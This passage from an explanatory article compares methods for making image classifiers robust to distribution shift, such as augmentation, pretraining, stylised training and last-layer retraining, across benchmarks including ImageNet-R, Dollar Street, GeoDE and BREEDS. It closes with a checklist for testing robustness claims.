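| DeepAugment | 60.4 | 54.2% | 57.8% | 30.5% | 59.1% |
| DeepAugment and AugMix | 53.6 | 51.7% | 53.2% | Not tested | Not tested |

Every method helps with damaged images and renditions, and the combination helps most. The augmentations don't include ImageNet-C's own corruptions, though speckle noise resembles the test's other noises, so a model trained with the combined method has learned something more general than how to handle those particular corruptions.

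The results look quite different on StreetView StoreFronts, a test in which a network sorts Google Street View pictures of shopfronts into 20 types of business, such as bakery, bank and pharmacy. The network trains on 200,000 pictures taken in the United States, Canada and Mexico in 2019. Pictures from 2017 or 2018, or from an older camera, raise the error by at most 1.4 points with any of the training methods, but pictures from France roughly double it.

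AugMix lowers the French error by only 1.3 points, and the other three methods raise it. Across the five networks, the French error changes almost one for one with the North American error (correlation 0.97), so AugMix's small gain in France is about what we would expect from its lower North American error. On ImageNet-R, by contrast, style transfer helped a lot even though it made the network slightly worse on photographs.

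Hendrycks and colleagues suggest that French buildings and shopfronts look different in ways that existing augmentation doesn't imitate. That seems right, since none of the methods makes an American pharmacy look like a French one. But the researchers could keep each version of the dataset for only 30 days, and they tested only single augmentations, so we don't know how the combination would have done. They also give no score for a network trained on French shopfronts, so we can't tell how much of the 56.7% error is avoidable.

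DeepFashion Remixed tests classifiers on images of clothing, varying the garment's size, how much of it is hidden, the viewpoint and the zoom. The test is scored by mean average precision, which is used for images that can have several labels; higher is better. The ordinary ResNet-50 falls from 77.6 to an average of 55.1 under these changes. Pretraining on the larger ImageNet gives the best shifted score, 58.3, but it also raises the unshifted score to 80.8, so the drop is still 22.5 points.

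Hendrycks and colleagues summarise their results by method. A plus means evidence that the method helps, and a minus means either no such evidence or evidence against it.

| Method | ImageNet-C | Real blur | ImageNet-A | ImageNet-R | Clothing | Shopfronts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Larger models | + | + | + | + | − | Not tested |
| Self-attention (layers that relate distant parts of an image) | + | + | + | − | − | Not tested |
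| Diverse augmentation | + | + | − | + | − | − |
| Pretraining | + | + | + | − | − | Not tested |

They call the table highly simplified, and two of its entries are easy to misread. Larger models get a plus on ImageNet-R for lower error, not for effective robustness. In the worked example, these models define the trend against which effective robustness is measured. The minus that pretraining gets on ImageNet-R is for pretraining with the larger ImageNet collection, not with the Instagram pictures described earlier.

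With the bigger ResNeXt-101, which method does better even depends on the test. The combined augmentation handles corruptions better, with an mCE of 44.5 against 51.7 for Instagram pretraining. But its error on ImageNet-R is 47.9%, about twice the Instagram model's 24.2%. The Instagram model may have seen similar drawings in pretraining, which could explain that difference. This can't explain its lead on ImageNet-A, which consists of photographs, where its accuracy is 45.4% against 11.5% for the augmented model.

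### Ninety-eight models on drawings and household objects

The shopfront experiment covers one network design and one foreign country. Richards, Kirichenko and colleagues compared 98 models, from small convolutional networks to large CLIP models, in *Does Progress On Object Recognition Benchmarks Improve Real-World Generalization?* (2023). They fitted a straight line relating ImageNet accuracy to accuracy on each of the other tests, without converting the accuracies to logits. Each line's slope is the gain on that test per point of ImageNet accuracy.

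| Test | Gain per ImageNet point | Fit (R²) |
|---|---|---|
| Dollar Street (household objects) | 0.53 | 0.93 |
| Repeat ImageNet test set | 1.18 | 0.99 |
| ImageNet-Sketch | 1.37 | 0.75 |
| ObjectNet (unusual poses and backgrounds) | 1.46 | 0.90 |
| ImageNet-R | 1.50 | 0.74 |

A model that scores ten points higher on ImageNet would typically score 15 points higher on ImageNet-R but only about five points higher on Dollar Street. The ratio of these two gains is 2.8, slightly more than the 2.5 in the paper's abstract.

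Part of the difference comes from the scoring. To test ImageNet-trained models, Richards and colleagues matched each Dollar Street class to an ImageNet class. "Roof" became "tile roof", "toys" became "toyshop" and every kind of light source became "table lamp". ImageNet has a separate class for thatch, so a model that correctly recognises a thatched roof gets no credit. Better recognition cannot earn those points, which flattens the slope. The CLIP models instead chose from Dollar Street's original class names, so the line mixes two kinds of scoring.

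Results on GeoDE, the collection of new photographs from six regions, suggest that the scoring isn't the whole explanation. GeoDE has different classes, and Richards and colleagues checked and corrected its matches by hand. Across the range of models, accuracy rose by 33.5 points on GeoDE and 18.9 on Dollar Street, compared with an average of 62.8 on ImageNet-R, ImageNet-Sketch and ObjectNet. However, models start from different levels on each test, and a test where weak models score near zero leaves more room for a large rise.

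### How the region gap changed

Richards and colleagues report that the region gap on Dollar Street, between Europe and Africa, more than tripled between the weakest models and the best. The comparison with ResNets is much less dramatic:

| Models | Gap on Dollar Street | Gap on GeoDE |
|---|---|---|
| ResNets, on average | 14.5 points | 5.0 points |
| Best CLIP model | 17.0 points | 6.5 points |

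A very weak model can't have a large accuracy gap between regions. To use invented figures, a model that recognises 8% of objects in Europe and 3% in Africa has a gap of only five points, though it is nearly useless in both places. If a better model reaches 60% and 43%, the gap more than triples to 17 points, but African users are far better off. The increase therefore reflects how bad the weakest models were more than any harm from progress.

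Still, the gap has not closed. As models improved on ImageNet, their accuracy on Dollar Street rose almost twice as fast in Europe as in Africa. On GeoDE, the two regions improved at similar rates, and better ImageNet scores did not predict a smaller gap. In the 2025 training runs described earlier, which used up to 100 billion image-text pairs, the largest model's income gap on Dollar Street stayed almost unchanged, though its GeoDE gap narrowed.

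Richards and colleagues then compared ResNet-50s trained in different ways. The combined DeepAugment and AugMix network, which had done well on renditions, narrowed the Dollar Street gap from 15.2 to 13.5 points but widened the GeoDE gap from 5.0 to 5.2. A network trained to rely less on texture widened the Dollar Street gap to 16.2 and narrowed the GeoDE gap to 4.7. Only AugMix narrowed both by a reasonable amount, to 14.2 and 3.1. Each result comes from a single network, so differences of about a point could easily be chance.

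Last-layer retraining on photographs from many countries had a much larger effect. Richards and colleagues retrained the final layer of a vision transformer on part of Dollar Street:

| | Dollar Street accuracy | Dollar Street gap | GeoDE accuracy | GeoDE gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 23.5% | 17.1 points | 65.4% | 4.9 points |
| After | 76.8% | 5.5 points | 77.0% | 1.6 points |

The 53-point rise on Dollar Street exaggerates the benefit, because the retrained layer also learned how the dataset uses its labels. It could have learned that a thatched roof counts as "tile roof". If photographs from the same home appear in both parts of the dataset, they would inflate the score further.

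The gap also shrank by two-thirds on GeoDE, which is better evidence because GeoDE contains none of the training photographs. But the test used only the 20 GeoDE classes whose labels overlap with Dollar Street's, so it doesn't show a benefit for objects missing from the retraining. The researchers also didn't report whether the new layer changed accuracy on drawings. An experiment that measured both the geographic gap and accuracy on drawings would directly test whether a geographic remedy carries over to renditions.

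### Robustness training and new breeds

Santurkar and colleagues tested four training methods on BREEDS, where a network must recognise subclasses missing from its training images. They used stylised images, random noise, "erase noise" (covering a random rectangle of the image) and adversarial training.

After training on stylised images, accuracy dropped on the other three tasks as well as on Living-17. The table gives a ResNet-18's accuracy on unseen subclasses before and after the researchers retrained the last layer on images of those subclasses.

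| Task | Ordinary, before | Stylised, before | Ordinary, after | Stylised, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Entity-13 | 61.5% | 50.2% | 76.7% | 65.9% |
| Entity-30 | 50.0% | 37.7% | 73.1% | 60.5% |
| Living-17 | 58.2% | 44.0% | 83.4% | 72.7% |
| Non-living-26 | 41.9% | 30.6% | 73.5% | 61.8% |

After retraining, the stylised networks are still 11 to 13 points behind, so their features apparently lack some information that helps with new subclasses. Santurkar and colleagues suggest that the missing information is texture.

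The networks in this experiment trained only on stylised images. Mixing these images with ordinary photographs, as developers usually do, might avoid much of the damage.

Erase noise gave small improvements, mostly within the margin of error. The effect of adversarial training depended on network size. With the milder setting and last-layer retraining, it raised a ResNet-50's accuracy on all four tasks, by 0.8 to 2.3 points, but lowered a ResNet-18's on all four.

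Gains don't carry over reliably even between sub-population tests. Yang and colleagues compared 20 algorithms, and the one that did best on Waterbirds scored 26.3% on Living-17, slightly below ordinary training at 27.7%.

### Whether shape bias predicts the other scores

If a single preference for texture caused many of these failures, testers could measure shape bias once and skip some of the other tests. Gavrikov and Keuper (2024), in *Can Biases in ImageNet Models Explain Generalization?*, checked this with 48 ResNet-50s that differ only in how they were trained. They ran every test on the same system with the same image preparation, because published scores often come from slightly different set-ups.

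The relationship between shape bias and accuracy was not the same on every test. On ordinary images, the correlation was strong and negative. On renditions and other changes of style, it was moderate and positive among networks without adversarial training. Among adversarially trained networks, the relationship was curved, and those with a shape bias of around 50% did best.

| Training | Shape bias | ImageNet | ImageNet-C | ImageNet-R |
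|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 21% | 76.2% | 41.1% | 36.2% |
| Modern recipe | 17% | 80.3% | 50.0% | 41.6% |
| DeepAugment and AugMix | 52% | 75.8% | 59.5% | 46.8% |
| Stylised images only | 81% | 60.2% | 39.8% | 40.2% |
| Mild adversarial training | 45% | 72.0% | 38.8% | 41.0% |
| Strong adversarial training | 72% | 54.5% | 28.8% | 34.8% |

The network trained with the modern recipe has the lowest shape bias in the table, but it recognises more renditions than the network with a shape bias of 81%. So a low shape bias doesn't justify rejecting a model before testing it on drawings. The network trained on stylised images scores higher than the ordinary one on ImageNet-R despite scoring 16 points lower on ImageNet, so stylised training does help with renditions relative to ordinary accuracy. However, the same kind of training lowered BREEDS scores.

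Even the moderate correlation for changes of style may be overstated. Gavrikov and Keuper average three tests for that category, including Stylized-ImageNet. Networks trained on stylised images score about 91% on it, partly because they saw that style in training. The study also has no sub-population test, so it can't show whether shape bias predicts accuracy on new breeds or in new countries.

### Are these separate abilities?

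The results fit the view that handling renditions such as drawings and handling new sub-populations are separate abilities. Augmentation helps with renditions but barely helps on images from France, and stylised training changes performance on ImageNet-R and BREEDS in opposite directions. There are several reasons to be cautious about this interpretation.

Scores on unfamiliar textures and unfamiliar sub-populations both depend on ordinary accuracy. Richards and colleagues found that the scores rise together across a wide range of models, so a buyer who knows only that one model is much better on ImageNet should expect it to do better on both. Evidence that the two are separate abilities therefore has to come from departures from this trend. Augmentation provides such evidence, because it lifts networks well above the trend on ImageNet-R, while their errors on French images still follow their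 errors on images from the home country.

Limits on the possible score are harder to rule out. Classifiers still make many errors on the French test, but some may come from wrong labels or from shopfronts that give no clue to the business. On Dollar Street, the label matching prevents some correct answers from counting. A method could therefore improve recognition on both tests without raising the scores.

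The tests also cover different objects. ImageNet-R has many animals and musical instruments, Dollar Street has household goods, and the shopfront test has buildings. A method that helps more with animals than with stoves would therefore seem to help only with drawings. ImageNet-Sketch partly solves this problem because it covers all 1,000 ImageNet classes. A tester could score it on only the classes that also appear in Dollar Street, then compare the gain on sketched stoves with the gain on photographed ones.

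Perhaps the most serious objection is that each remedy supplies information about only one shift. Repainted photographs vary the surfaces of objects but include no French bakeries, and photographs from poor homes include unfamiliar stoves but no cartoons. We would therefore see the same pattern of results if networks had a single ability to generalise but needed examples of each kind of variation. The experiments support a narrower claim, that the remedies are largely separate, which is more useful to someone deciding what to add to a training set.

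Finally, there are few independent tests of each type. ImageNet-R includes drawings from ImageNet-Sketch, the four BREEDS tasks all come from ImageNet, and the shopfront result comes from a single country, France. The drop might have been much smaller in a country with more familiar-looking shops.

### Testing a claim that a new method improves robustness

1. Train the old and new versions with the same network design and the same amount of training, several times each. Prepare the test images identically for both.
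2. Measure both versions' matched baselines for each shifted test.
3. Collect scores for at least a dozen ordinary models whose accuracy spans that of the two versions, and fit the trend. If it bends, as on ImageNet-A, fit each part separately.
4. Report the gain in shifted accuracy next to the effective robustness. A gain with no effective robustness is still useful to a buyer, but it is evidence of a better classifier in general.
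5. Include at least one test each of corruptions, renditions, missing subclasses and new countries, and name any that the method made worse.
6. Where possible, train a reference model on images like those in the shifted test. If it does no better than the new version, the remaining errors may lie in the test images or their labels.
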